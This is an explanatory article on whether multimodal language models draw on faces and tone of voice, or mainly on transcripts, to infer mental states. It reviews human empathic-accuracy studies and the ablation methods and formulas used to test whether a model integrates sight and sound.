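# Do Multimodal Language Models Use Sight and Sound to Infer Mental States, or Mainly the Transcript?

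## What are the cues to a mental state, and how does a model receive them?

Multimodal language models take images, video or sound as input alongside text. An omni model takes video, sound and text together. Researchers test multimodal models with questions about what the people in a scene believe, want, feel or intend. A correct answer may rest on a person's face, tone of voice or words, or merely on how the question was phrased, and researchers cannot tell which from the score alone.

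Suppose a man, typing on his phone, tells a colleague that he has moved their presentation to Friday evening. She says "Great, thanks" in a flat voice and looks out of the window. That morning she told a friend about her concert tickets for Friday. Her words express approval. Her prosody (the pitch, loudness, rhythm and quality of the voice) shows no enthusiasm, but a tired person might sound the same. She may have looked away because she wants the conversation to end, or because something outside caught her eye. The concert tickets give her a reason to be disappointed but don't show how she took the news. An observer with all of these cues will probably conclude that she is annoyed and that "great" was sarcastic.

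### Theory of mind and its seven abilities

Psychologists call the ability to work out what someone believes, knows, wants, feels or intends theory of mind. Several tests of language models borrow their list of abilities from research on young children. Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, collected 220 measures from 830 studies and sorted them into seven categories, called the Abilities in Theory of Mind Space (ATOMS). The scene in the office has an example of each.

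| Ability | What the observer works out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What a person knows or does not know | He does not know about the tickets |
| Emotions | What a person feels, including hidden feelings | She is annoyed |
| Desires | What a person wants or prefers | She wants Friday evening free |
| Beliefs | What a person takes to be true, rightly or wrongly | He thinks the new time suits her |
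| Intentions | What a person is trying to do | She thanks him to end the conversation |
| Percepts | What a person can see or hear | With his eyes on the phone, he cannot see her turn away |
| Non-literal communication | What a person means beyond the literal words | "Great" is sarcasm |

The man's mistake about the new time is a false belief, and psychologists have studied false beliefs far more than anything else on the list. In the best-known test, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, a second doll moves it to a box, and the child is asked where Sally will look for it. About three quarters of the studies that Beaudoin and colleagues reviewed used some measure of belief. Few of the children's measures relied on words alone, since experimenters acted out the stories with figures or showed pictures. Tests of language models mostly left out the pictures. *Theory of Mind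 in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that written stories were still the main format, so much of the evidence on theory of mind in language models up to then came from text. The video benchmarks it surveyed used computer-generated household scenes.

Beaudoin and colleagues also distinguish theory of mind from the lower, perceptual process of sorting facial expressions and tones of voice into emotions, and from situational shortcuts such as guessing that someone wearing black at a cemetery is sad. On this strict view, a system shows theory of mind if it infers that the woman is hiding her annoyance from her colleague, but not if it only labels her voice "flat". Video benchmarks usually test perception and theory of mind together, so a model that answers wrongly may have missed the averted face, or may have detected it and drawn the wrong conclusion.

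### From a video to tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Each token enters the network as a long list of numbers, and pictures and sounds must be converted to the same form before the network can process them together with a question. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (Qwen Team, 2026), the September report on an omni model from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a recent way to do this.

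The system first picks still frames from the video. A separate network, the vision encoder, cuts each frame into small squares and turns them into lists of numbers. In a typical setup described in *OmniGround* (2026), each square is 14 by 14 pixels, two consecutive frames are treated as one unit, and each block of four neighbouring squares is then merged into one visual token. Each token covers 28 by 28 pixels over two frames, so a face 56 pixels across takes about four tokens per pair of frames.

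The system first converts the soundtrack into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An audio encoder then compresses the chart into one token for every 160 milliseconds, roughly the length of a syllable. The team's earlier model, described in Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), used one token for every 80 milliseconds.

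Small trained layers called adapters then convert the output of both encoders into the format of the language model's own tokens. The last step puts everything into one sequence, ordered by time. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026) describes how the older Qwen2.5-Omni places the visual tokens for a short stretch of video first, then the audio tokens for the same stretch, before moving to the next stretch. Newer versions add written timestamps because purely numerical time codes grew too sparse over long videos, according to Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026). The tokens for the woman's face and voice therefore end up near each other in the same sequence as the text of the question, and the language model computes its answer from that sequence, word by word.

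Cues can get lost at each of these steps. Frame sampling determines which looks and gestures reach the model. *CineMME* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini-3 Pro on film clips at the model's default rate of one frame per second, so a quick glance could fall between two frames. Sampling is often much sparser. *MoMentS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a set of questions about mental states in short films, gave video models 64 frames per question. The longer version of the clips averaged 388 seconds, or about one frame every six seconds.

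An audio encoder may lose tone of voice because of how it is trained. About 90% of the training data for Qwen3-Omni's audio encoder was speech recognition data, where the target is the written words. The Qwen Team again used machine-made transcriptions as the target when pretraining the encoder of Qwen3.8-Omni. This kind of training favours the features that distinguish one word from another and gives the encoder much less reason to preserve the difference between a flat "great" and a warm one. The encoders may still keep some of that difference, since the remaining tenth of the Qwen3-Omni data covered audio understanding more broadly, and the team later trained all parts of Qwen3.8-Omni together on a further 0.7 trillion tokens of audio data. Only tests of the finished model can show how much prosody survives.

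Many systems have no audio encoder. Instead, a speech recogniser transcribes the dialogue, and the language model reads the transcript, with or without video frames. Villa-Cueva and colleagues used such a pipeline for the models in their test that cannot process sound. They point out that a transcript omits intonation and background noise, and that the recogniser passes any errors on to the language model. A bare transcript also leaves out who is speaking and to whom. It records the woman's reply only as two words of apparent gratitude. In one of the film questions, a woman fails to protect herself because she did not see a man come up behind her, and the dialogue may not mention where he stood.

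How much a transcript loses depends on the mental state. *What Does the Model See?* (2026) cites a comparison in which human coders rated parliamentary speeches from transcripts and from video. The transcripts conveyed whether a speech was positive or negative, but not its emotional arousal, meaning how worked up the speaker was. Text can also include descriptions of voice and face. The system in *SMILE-Next* (2026) wrote such descriptions into the text it gave a language model, which then did better than audio-visual models at detecting, classifying and explaining laughter. A pipeline that adds "flat voice, looks away" beside the woman's line keeps much of what a plain transcript loses, as long as the component writing the note recognises the cue.

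Omni models have trouble connecting a voice to a person. Liu and colleagues asked Gemini-3 Pro to mark when each line was spoken and which face belonged to the speaker. Its time spans overlapped with the correct ones by 68%, but its face boxes overlapped by less than 8%. This may do little harm in an office with two people, but at a dinner table with eight, a model that attributes a sarcastic remark to the wrong guest will misread both that guest and the actual speaker.

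### Access, use and integration

Papers on this subject often fail to distinguish whether a model has access to a cue, uses it, or integrates it with other evidence, though each claim needs separate evidence. A model has access to a cue if the cue enters the network in a form that still distinguishes one case from another, for instance if the audio tokens for a flat "great" differ from those for a cheerful one. It uses the cue if changing the cue changes the answer, for instance if the model calls the speaker pleased when a cheerful recording replaces the flat one. It integrates the cue if it combines it with other evidence to reach an answer that neither supports alone. For example, it would call the remark sarcastic because the speaker says "great" in a flat voice, but would not call "the meeting is on Friday" sarcastic in the same voice.

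The cues a model receives depend on what the tester supplies as well as what the model can process. *GroupToM-Bench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how models understand groups. It counts as multimodal, but each scenario consists of a dialogue and a single generated picture, so the model receives no voice or movement.

A model can receive information without using it in its answer. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) took short videos and replaced the soundtrack of half of them with the sound of something else. They asked the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni to describe what it saw and heard. Its descriptions scored 23% for fidelity to the sound on the mismatched videos, against 60% on the untouched ones. When the researchers decoded the audio tokens inside the network into words, they found the right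 sounds much more often, with a score of 61.4%. The videos were about engines, horses and keyboards, so the study does not measure how much information about tone of voice is lost in this way.

It is harder to show that a model integrates sight and sound than to show that it uses them. *MMOU* (2026), a general test of video understanding, compares models given sound, silent video, or both. On multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.1% with sound, 39.9% with video and 57.5% with both. Qwen3-Omni scored 35.6%, 36.3% and 36.3%, so adding sound to video did not raise its score. When it had to write its own answers, however, its score rose from 1.62 with video to 2.81 with both, so the multiple-choice results alone would have understated how much it gained from sound. Gemini's higher score with both does not by itself establish integration, because a model that answers some questions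 from the sound and others from the picture will also do better with both, even if it never combines them on a single question.

### Redundant, unique and jointly informative cues

How much a model could gain from a second cue depends on how the cues relate to each other. Information theory has a vocabulary for this, partial information decomposition, which *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) credits to Williams and Beer in 2010. It starts from mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two cues A and B and a mental state M, it splits the total into four parts, none of them negative:

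I(A, B; M) = R + U(A) + U(B) + S

*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) defines the parts for vision and language, but the definitions also apply to other pairs of cues. R is redundant information, which either cue supplies on its own. U(A) is unique information that only cue A supplies, and U(B) is the same for cue B. S is synergistic information, available only from both cues together. Cues that provide synergistic information are jointly informative.

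In the office scene, the flat voice and the averted face are largely redundant as signs of displeasure. If the two always agreed across a set of scenes, an observer with only the sound could judge displeasure just as well as one who also had the picture. The concert tickets are unique to the words, since neither her face nor her tone could reveal them, and the phone in the man's hand is unique to the picture. For sarcasm, the words and the voice are jointly informative, because the sarcasm lies in the mismatch between "great" and the tone in which it is said.

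A simplified calculation shows how strong this can be. Suppose the words and the tone are each warm or cold equally often, independently of each other, and a speaker is sincere exactly when the two match. Someone who has only the words or only the tone learns nothing about sincerity (0 bits), because the speaker is sincere half the time either way. Someone who has both always knows the answer, which is 1 bit, all of it synergistic. In real conversation, however, most people who say "great" mean it, so the words alone are a fair guide, and a model that always trusts them will be right more often than not.

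The labels depend on the question as well as the cue. The averted face is redundant if the question is whether the woman is pleased, and unique if the question is where she is looking. The labels also depend on whether M stands for her actual state or for the model's answer. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, apply the method to answers. They hold the text of the question fixed and estimate what video and sound each contribute to the model's decision. When Qwen2.5-Omni and VITA-1.5 answered questions about music videos that called for both sight and sound, information unique to one input still contributed the most, with more of it from vision than from sound. Two cues may therefore be jointly informative about a person but contribute separately, or hardly at all, to the model's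 answer.

### The dispute over the video's contribution

Some researchers think recent results show that models can read behaviour from video. *PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark for social understanding published in October, supports this view. On the same 1,000 questions, the open model Qwen3.5-9B scored 67.0 with the transcript, 73.4 with frames from the video and 76.5 with both. A MiniCPM model scored lower overall, but it also did better with frames than with the transcript, and best with both.

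Sceptics can point out that Qwen3.5-9B scored 64.0 on the same test from the questions and answer options alone, so all the evidence together added 12.5 points. Villa-Cueva and colleagues describe the gains from video in their film questions as modest and conclude that models underuse visual information. In the November tests by Liu and colleagues, adding video to sound raised Gemini-3 Pro's score from 67.5% to 79.4% on perception questions but lowered it from 70.9% to 68.0% on social questions. With only about 400 social questions, that drop could be due to chance, but the result still gives no evidence that the model benefits from seeing faces.

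Both camps agree that the average gain is often small, but they disagree about why. A model may be ignoring the faces, or the faces may repeat what the dialogue already reveals, in which case even a perfect observer would gain little from them. Averages also hide large gains in some categories. In one category of *PsycheMME*, adding frames to the transcript raised the Qwen model's score by 30.7 points and MiniCPM's by 45.2, several times the gain over the whole test.

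## How much do people learn from words, voices and faces?

If the faces in a scene mostly repeat what the dialogue reveals, seeing them should add little to people's understanding. Psychologists have tested this by giving some people a filmed conversation and others only the sound, the silent video or a transcript, then comparing how well each group infers the speakers' mental states. The results give a human standard for judging whether a model relies too heavily on words.

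### The empathic accuracy method

Most of this research measures empathic accuracy, the ability to infer what someone is thinking and feeling from moment to moment. The psychologist William Ickes and colleagues introduced the usual method in 1990, and *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) explains it. Researchers film a speaker in a conversation or interview. The speaker watches the recording, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Observers then watch the same recording, stopped at the same points, and write down what they believe the speaker was thinking or feeling. Coders score each guess by how closely it matches what the speaker wrote.

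*Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm* (Hall and Schmid Mast, 2007) describes a test in which one speaker had written "BORED!" Observers earned two points for guessing that the speaker felt uninterested and bored, one for guessing "calm, just listening," and none for guessing that the speaker was interested.

Strangers do badly at guessing what someone is thinking. In a study by Hodges and Kezer, 326 American students watched interviews with men from the Middle East and guessed the men's thoughts. Their average accuracy was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Although the men seldom said aloud what they were thinking, students whose guesses stayed closer to the men's words were more accurate. Guesses that matched common stereotypes about Middle Eastern men also tended to be more accurate. People can apply a stereotype without paying attention to the individual, so they, like models,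 can score some points without using the evidence in the scene.

### Taking away the picture, the voice or the words

Hall and Schmid Mast filmed students arguing about the most influential films of the past decade. They chose 16 moments from six speakers and gave each observer one of four versions: the full video, the sound, the silent video or a transcript. Observers given the standard instruction to infer thoughts and feelings scored 9.06 out of 32 with the full video, 8.86 with only the sound, 6.12 with the transcript and 4.15 with the silent video. When the researchers shuffled some observers' answers so that they no longer matched the moments, the score was 1.89, so even the silent video helped a little.

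Words contributed most to accuracy, but people who read the transcript still scored about 30% lower than people who listened. An earlier experiment by Gesn and Ickes (1999) also suggested that words matter most. They filtered a video's soundtrack so that observers could hear the tone but not make out the words. Those observers did far worse than people who had the full video or the unfiltered soundtrack alone. The latter two groups did about equally well.

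The method may favour words, because observers have to describe a state of mind in writing. *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy* (Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner, 2009) avoided this by using a slider. Speakers told emotional stories from their own lives, then watched the recordings and moved the slider to show how negative or positive they had felt at each moment. Observers rated the speakers' feelings with the same slider, and the researchers correlated the two sets of ratings. The correlation was 0.47 with sound and picture, 0.31 with sound alone and 0.21 with the silent picture. It was still higher with sound alone than with picture alone, even though a slider records only how good or bad someone feels, not what they are thinking.

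Kraus (2017), in *Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy*, reported that seeing the speaker makes people less accurate at judging emotions. In the last of five experiments, 406 observers followed pairs of friends teasing each other and rated how strongly each friend felt 23 emotions. Kraus measured how far these ratings were from the friends' own, so lower scores meant greater accuracy. One group heard a monotone computer voice read the transcript.

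| Study | Measure | Sound and picture | Sound only | Picture only | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and Schmid Mast | Points out of 32 | 9.06 | 8.86 | 4.15 | 6.12 |
| Zaki and colleagues | Correlation with speaker's ratings | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.21 | not tested |
| Kraus, fifth experiment | Average error, 0 to 8 (lower is better) | 2.54 | 2.41 | 2.73 | 2.97 (computer voice) |

All three studies found that people learn more from sound than from a silent picture. Their results differ on whether adding the picture to the sound helps. Kraus argues that a visible face draws attention away from the voice, and found a similar small advantage for voice alone when strangers talked in a dark room or turned off the video in a call. But the difference in the fifth experiment was 0.13 points on a nine-point scale. *Voice-only does not meaningfully improve detection of emotions*, a 2018 comment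 on the study, reanalysed all five experiments and judged the advantage too slight to matter in practice. The advantage was also no longer significant when Kraus instead scored three of the experiments by correlating each observer's profile of ratings with the speaker's. The data therefore better support the view that the picture added nothing than the view that it made people less accurate.

Later studies mostly agree with that reading. *The contribution of linguistic and visual cues to physiological synchrony* (Jospe, Genzer and colleagues, 2020) found no gain from adding picture to sound among 72 observers. *Mu rhythm suppression over sensorimotor regions is associated with greater empathic accuracy* (Genzer, Ong and colleagues, 2022) also found no gain, in experiments with 20 Americans and 46 Israelis. Zaki co-authored both papers. *Differential impacts of audiovisual information on empathic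 accuracy in people with schizophrenia* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) reported that 50 healthy volunteers were about equally accurate with sound alone, with real video and with an animated avatar, though each volunteer judged only two clips per version. The large gain in the 2009 study may be partly due to its design, since the observers who had both sound and picture came from an earlier experiment.

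The studies also disagree about words without the speaker's own voice. In the film discussions, transcript readers did somewhat better than viewers of silent video, though the difference was not statistically significant. In the teasing experiment, listeners to the computer voice did clearly worse than viewers of silent video. Teasing may explain the disagreement. One friend called the other "Attention Deficit", which sounds affectionate in a playful voice and contemptuous in a flat one. Unlike a transcript, a monotone voice also adds a misleading tone.

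None of these experiments gave observers a transcript with silent video, which is what many multimodal models receive. Seeing a face helped people little when they could already hear the voice. It might help more when they have only the written words, because the face could provide some of the information the voice would have provided.

### Thoughts and feelings

In the study by Hall and Schmid Mast, the small average gain from the picture differed between thoughts and feelings. Half of the 16 moments were thoughts, such as "Why am I doing this?", and half were feelings, such as "beaten". The researchers varied the instructions, asking some observers for thoughts only and others for feelings only. Under every instruction, observers with the full video did better on feelings than observers with sound alone, by 0.6 to 1.0 points out of 16. On thoughts, they did worse under two of the three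 instructions. Each group had only 11 to 21 people, so chance could explain some of these differences.

Observers also seem to attend to different things when inferring feelings than when inferring thoughts. For feelings, the moments that people read well from the full video tended to be those that others read well from the silent picture, with a correlation of 0.47, while for thoughts the correlation was −0.06. Sixteen moments are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference fits the office scene, where only the words could reveal the concert tickets.

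An observer probably learns more from a frown than from a smile. The speakers filmed by Zaki and colleagues showed more intense expressions when they described good events than bad ones, perhaps because people smile out of politeness. Viewers of the silent video read naturally expressive speakers better than reserved ones, but only when the stories were about bad events. For good events, expressive speakers were easier to read from the sound, because they used more emotional language.

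Skill at reading expressions may not carry over to reading thoughts. According to *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds and Prosocial Outcomes* (2024), the few studies that measured both skills found no relationship between them.

### When tone and wording disagree

Most of the speakers in these studies had no reason to say one thing and mean another. Zaki and colleagues suspect that their speakers' tone usually matched their words and was therefore redundant. They did not test cases where tone and words conflict, as they do in sarcasm and may do when a speaker is concealing something.

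Ben-David and colleagues created the Test for Rating of Emotions in Speech to measure how wording and tone affect the emotion people hear. In their 2016 study, 80 English speakers heard sentences whose wording and tone expressed the same emotion or different ones, such as a happy sentence spoken in a sad voice. In separate ratings, they judged the sentence as a whole, the wording alone and the tone alone. Tone influenced the overall ratings more than wording did, and listeners could not fully ignore either one when told to. The team described the two channels as "separate but not separable", a summary that Jing and Laban (2026) repeat in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*.

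This is consistent with the finding that words contribute most to empathic accuracy. Ben-David's listeners rated the emotion that a performed sentence conveyed, so there was no real feeling for them to identify. The experiment shows which cue influences listeners more when the two conflict, but not how often that cue is correct in everyday talk.

People who hear the words but little of the tone have trouble judging sincerity. Cochlear implants, electronic devices that restore some hearing, convey words much better than pitch. In *Perception of speaker sincerity in complex social interactions by cochlear implant users* (2022), users who had understood what a speaker said still sometimes misjudged whether the speaker meant it. How well they understood the words did not predict how well they judged sincerity, but the study had only about 15 participants.

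### Where the figures 55, 38 and 7 come from

A popular claim holds that communication is 55% facial expression, 38% tone of voice and 7% words. The figures come from two experiments that the psychologist Albert Mehrabian published with colleagues in 1967. In one, listeners heard single words such as "dear", "maybe" and "terrible" in a positive, neutral or negative tone and judged the speaker's attitude. Tone affected their judgements more than the meaning of the word did. In the other, participants heard only the word "maybe" in different tones and saw photographs of faces expressing liking, neutrality or dislike. The face had about one and a half times as much influence as the voice. Mehrabian combined the results into a formula:

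perceived liking = 0.07 × liking in the words + 0.38 × liking in the voice + 0.55 × liking in the face

Mehrabian's formula describes how much a speaker seems to like someone when the cues are inconsistent. Neither experiment varied words, voice and face together, and the meaning of a single word conveys very little. A listener could not learn from tone of voice that a presentation has moved to Friday evening. Mehrabian later wrote that the formula applies only when people are communicating feelings or attitudes.

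The figures are still cited as a general law. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict*, a proposal for detecting hidden emotions, state that the figures describe how people convey emotion in daily interactions. That claim is hard to reconcile with the film discussions, where people who had only the words did at least as well as people who had only the picture, even when judging feelings. A designer who accepted the 7% figure would also be wrong to treat every model that relies on dialogue as defective.

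### When to override the words

A sensible observer weighs each cue by how reliable it is in the situation. In the office scene, suppose that 90 out of 100 people who reply "Great, thanks" mean it. Suppose 20% of the sincere replies sound flat, because some people are tired, and 80% of the insincere ones do. Then 18 sincere replies and 8 insincere ones sound flat. A flat "great" is still sincere 69% of the time (18 out of 26), so the observer should believe the words.

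Now suppose the observer knows about the concert tickets, and that only 50 out of 100 people in the woman's position would be sincere. If sincere and insincere people use a flat voice as often as before, there would be 10 sincere flat replies and 40 insincere ones. The chance that she means it falls to 20%, so the observer should now conclude that she probably doesn't mean "great". Her tone is the same in both cases, and the conclusion changes because of something she said that morning. A good judge of sarcasm therefore needs the rest of the transcript as well as the voice.

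Concealed emotions are harder to detect because people can control their faces as well as their words. Kraus cites an experiment in which people hid their reactions to pleasant or unpleasant material so well that observers detected the deception only slightly better than chance. Kraus argues that the voice is harder to control, but the people in the five experiments had no incentive to lie, so the results don't show that people can detect lies by listening. A mismatch between cues doesn't prove concealment either, because it can also come from mixed emotions or a person's usual way of expressing themselves, as Wang and Zhou point out.

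How much people need to see also depends on the scenes a tester chooses. Hall and Schmid Mast describe a 1977 test by Archer and Akert in which a transcript of the conversation did not help observers interpret social situations. Archer and Akert had picked scenes in which the words revealed little. A benchmark built from ordinary talk will reward a model for following the dialogue, as people often do, so scenes like Archer and Akert's would better show whether the model can use anything else.

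## How can removing an input show whether a model integrates it?

In a modality ablation, researchers ask a model the same questions several times, each time with different evidence missing, and compare the scores. Psychologists tested people in much the same way, with silent videos and transcripts. One comparison may be enough to show that a model uses an input, but showing that it integrates two inputs takes more conditions, and usually questions that the testers have sorted by the evidence they require.

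### Six conditions for one scene

A filmed scene with dialogue can be tested under six basic conditions. The question and its answer options stay the same in every condition. The model must also stay the same, because a text-only model and an omni model differ in more than their inputs.

| What the model receives | Accuracy | What a correct answer can rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Acc(none) | Guessing, general knowledge, clues in the wording |
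| Transcript | Acc(T) | The above and the words spoken |
| Silent video | Acc(V) | Faces, gestures, setting, any writing on screen |
| Transcript with silent video | Acc(VT) | Words and picture, but no tone |
| Sound | Acc(S) | Words, tone and background noise |
| Sound with video | Acc(SV) | Everything in the clip |

The first row is the question-only baseline, which is needed to interpret the other scores. In *PsycheMME*, for example, adding the transcripts raised Qwen3.5-9B's score only three points above this baseline.

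Testers can remove the question too. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about Polish pictures, then repeated the multiple-choice items with only the picture and the answer options. Six model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, still chose the expected answer 40% to 56% of the time, compared with 45% to 66% with the question included. A model can often pick the option that best fits the picture without knowing the question. In a film test, for example, "she is annoyed" may be the only option that fits the face on screen.

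A soundtrack contains words as well as tone. If a model's score falls when a tester mutes the clip, the model may have missed the flat voice, or it may not know what anyone said. The difference Acc(SV) − Acc(V) measures both losses together. Acc(SV) − Acc(VT), which compares sound with a transcript, comes closer to measuring tone, but it also reflects how well the model recognises speech. The cleanest comparison needs a seventh condition, in which the model receives the transcript, the video and the sound. Because the model has the written words with or without the sound, any gain over Acc(VT) must come from tone, timing, background noise or a clearer idea of who is speaking.

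### Two formulas

The simplest measure of what video contributes is the gain from video given text:

gain = Acc(VT) − Acc(T)

If the testers have ruled out chance and side effects of the format, a positive gain shows that the model uses the video. It does not show that the model integrates the video with other inputs, because, as Fang and colleagues point out, an ablation score does not separate unique from synergistic information.

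A gain near zero may mean that the model ignores the video, that the video repeats the transcript, or that the model's score is already too low to fall much. In *OmniAssistBench* (2026), a test of omni models as assistants, removing the sound hardly changed the scores on some tasks, probably because the models were already failing those tasks and muting the clip mostly replaced one wrong answer with another.

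The gain can also be negative. *PragMatch* (2026) tested whether models can tell a meaningful clash between picture and text from a plain mismatch. Three of the four models did better without the picture. LLaVA-v1.6-7B, for example, scored 71.6% from the text alone and 50.6% with the picture. The picture clearly affected the answers, so a negative gain is not evidence that a model ignores an input.

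The interaction compares the value of the video with and without the transcript:

interaction = Acc(VT) − Acc(V) − Acc(T) + Acc(none)

The formula is easier to read as [Acc(VT) − Acc(T)] − [Acc(V) − Acc(none)]. The first bracket is the accuracy the video adds when the model already has the transcript, and the second is the accuracy it adds when the model has only the question. A positive interaction means the video adds more accuracy with the transcript than without it, and a negative one means it adds less, usually because the two contain overlapping information.

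### An invented test of 100 questions

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. Either the text or the video is enough to answer 50 of them, 30 need only the text, 10 need only the video, and 10 need both. When a model lacks the evidence it needs, it guesses and is right a quarter of the time. The table gives the expected number of correct answers for two models. Both use each source perfectly, but only one, the integrator, combines them.

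| Evidence required | Questions | Question only | Text | Video | Both, integrator | Both, never combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either source | 50 | 12.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Text | 30 | 7.5 | 30 | 7.5 | 30 | 30 |
| Video | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Text and video together | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Total | 100 | 25 | 85 | 70 | 100 | 92.5 |

Video adds 15 points to the integrator's score and 7.5 to the score of the model that never combines its sources. Without the table, a tester who saw a gain of 7.5 could not tell what produced it, because a model that solved all ten joint questions but could only guess at the ten video questions would also score 92.5.

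The interaction is 100 − 70 − 85 + 25 = −30 for the perfect integrator and −37.5 for the other model. Both are negative because of the 50 redundant questions, which either source can answer alone and which contribute 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.75 each. A question that needs one particular source contributes 0. A joint question contributes +0.75 if the model integrates the sources and 0 if it does not, so the ten joint questions raise the integrator's total by only 7.5 points, from −37.5 to −30. Even a perfect integrator has a positive interaction only if the test contains more joint questions than redundant ones.

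A positive interaction is therefore more informative than a negative one. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro's results for sound and video in *MMOU* imply a positive interaction if the model would have scored above 17.5% on the questions alone. But a model that performs poorly on clips with the sound or picture removed would produce the same pattern without integrating anything, because its scores on sound alone and video alone would be too low.

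Some researchers use Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for a score among the inputs. An input's value is the average of what it adds over every possible order of adding the inputs. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) does this for video, sound and text. With only two inputs, video and text, the value for video is half of [Acc(V) − Acc(none)] + [Acc(VT) − Acc(T)]. For the perfect integrator, that is half of (45 + 15), or 30 points, and the text receives the other 45 of the 75 points above guessing. The method splits the credit for both redundant and joint information evenly between the inputs, so it cannot show integration either.

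### Sorting questions by what they require

The two models in the example differ only on the ten joint questions, where one gets everything right and the other guesses. Testers who know which questions those are can compare the models' scores on them instead of relying on the average.

Henry, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted items this way in *OmniGUI*, a test in which models operate a smartphone. Annotators first saw only a still screenshot and judged whether it determined the next action. They then received the video and sound and marked these as critical, helpful or irrelevant to each task. A second annotator labelled 100 of the tasks and largely agreed. Removing video and sound lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 5.6 points on average. Accuracy fell from 57.9% to 48.9% on tasks where they were critical, but only from 69.0% to 68.9% on tasks where they were irrelevant.

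Sorting the tasks also showed that irrelevant input can lower a model's score. On the tasks where video and sound were irrelevant, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.3% with them and 48.3% with the screenshot alone. In a film test, a similar effect could cancel out a real benefit on other questions, and the average would make it look as if the model ignored the picture.

The natural way to sort questions about mental states is to test people with the same inputs removed. One group reads the transcript, a second watches the silent video, and a third has both. A question is joint if most people in each of the first two groups get it wrong and most in the third get it right. Separate groups are safer than giving one group the sources in turn, because people who have read the transcript can't forget it before watching the silent video. If people with both sources still disagree, the question may have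 no clear answer, and a model's failure on it means little.

Human results also show whether the sources are equally informative. Al Nazi and colleagues tested models on things that people can recognise from video, sound or text, such as a barking dog. On the real recordings, annotators recognised them 94.5% of the time from video alone, 94.4% from text and 93.1% from sound. These scores rule out the explanation that models lost far more accuracy from corrupted text than from corrupted video because the text was easier for people to understand. In tests built from film scenes, the sources are rarely this equally informative.

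Sorting questions by the model's own failures is riskier. In the invented test, a model with only the text gets about 15 questions wrong. If the tester adds the video and asks those 15 again, a model that ignores the video but guesses afresh will get about four right, and the tester may conclude that the video corrected a quarter of the failures. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compared models with people, also examined the items that each model missed without the picture. As a statistical control, it shuffled each model's right and wrong answers among items of similar difficulty and similar results without the picture, to see what pattern would arise by chance.

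### Deleting, blanking, swapping and captioning

The formulas assume that testers can take away an input and change nothing else. Every practical method changes something else as well.

Deleting the input is the most direct method, but some models will not run without a picture. *HumanVQA* therefore gave most of its models only the question and options, and gave the rest a plain grey image. Even models that accept a question alone may respond to it oddly. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), a LLaVA model answered 94% of 300 yes-or-no questions correctly with the picture and 88% with about half of it blacked out. Without any picture, it answered "no" every time, regardless of how the question was worded. It scored 50%, the same as random guessing, because half of the correct answers were "no".

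Models also differ in how they respond to a missing picture. In the test by Kołos and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 got 4% of the multiple-choice questions right without the picture and Qwen3.5-397B got 29%, though their scores with the full input were within five points. Perhaps one model guesses where the other declines to answer. If so, the drop in score partly measures how often each model guesses.

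Testers can blank an input by replacing the video with black frames or the sound with silence. This keeps the usual format, but the content may be unlike anything the model met in training. Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025), in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, found that an older model, PandaGPT, could not produce coherent answers when the frames were black. That failure is little evidence of how it uses sight. A blank can also mislead, since films contain black screens and silent rooms. With open models, testers can instead alter the representations inside the network. Fang and colleagues replaced those for the sound or the video with random noise that had the same average and spread as real ones. This keeps the size of the disturbance realistic, though the noise still resembles no real clip.

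Swapping in the video or soundtrack from another clip gives the model a realistic input that may contradict the rest of the clip. The contradiction can help show which input the model relies on. In the study by Chen, Chakka and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite identified the sound in 59.2% of clips after the testers replaced the soundtrack with silence, so it must have been inferring the sound from the picture. When they dubbed in a different sound, its accuracy fell to between 1% and 4%. This drop showed that the model answered mostly from the picture even when the clip had sound, which the silent test alone could not have shown.

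The same contradiction makes a swap a poor measure of what the original input contributed. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose phrases such as "mine" or "this one" for objects on a table. The written prompts already gave clues such as who was speaking and how near the object was. A model might do well on such a task without the picture, yet fail if an unrelated picture contradicted the prompt. Swapping the pictures could then make the model seem to depend on them almost completely, even if deleting them barely affected its answers.

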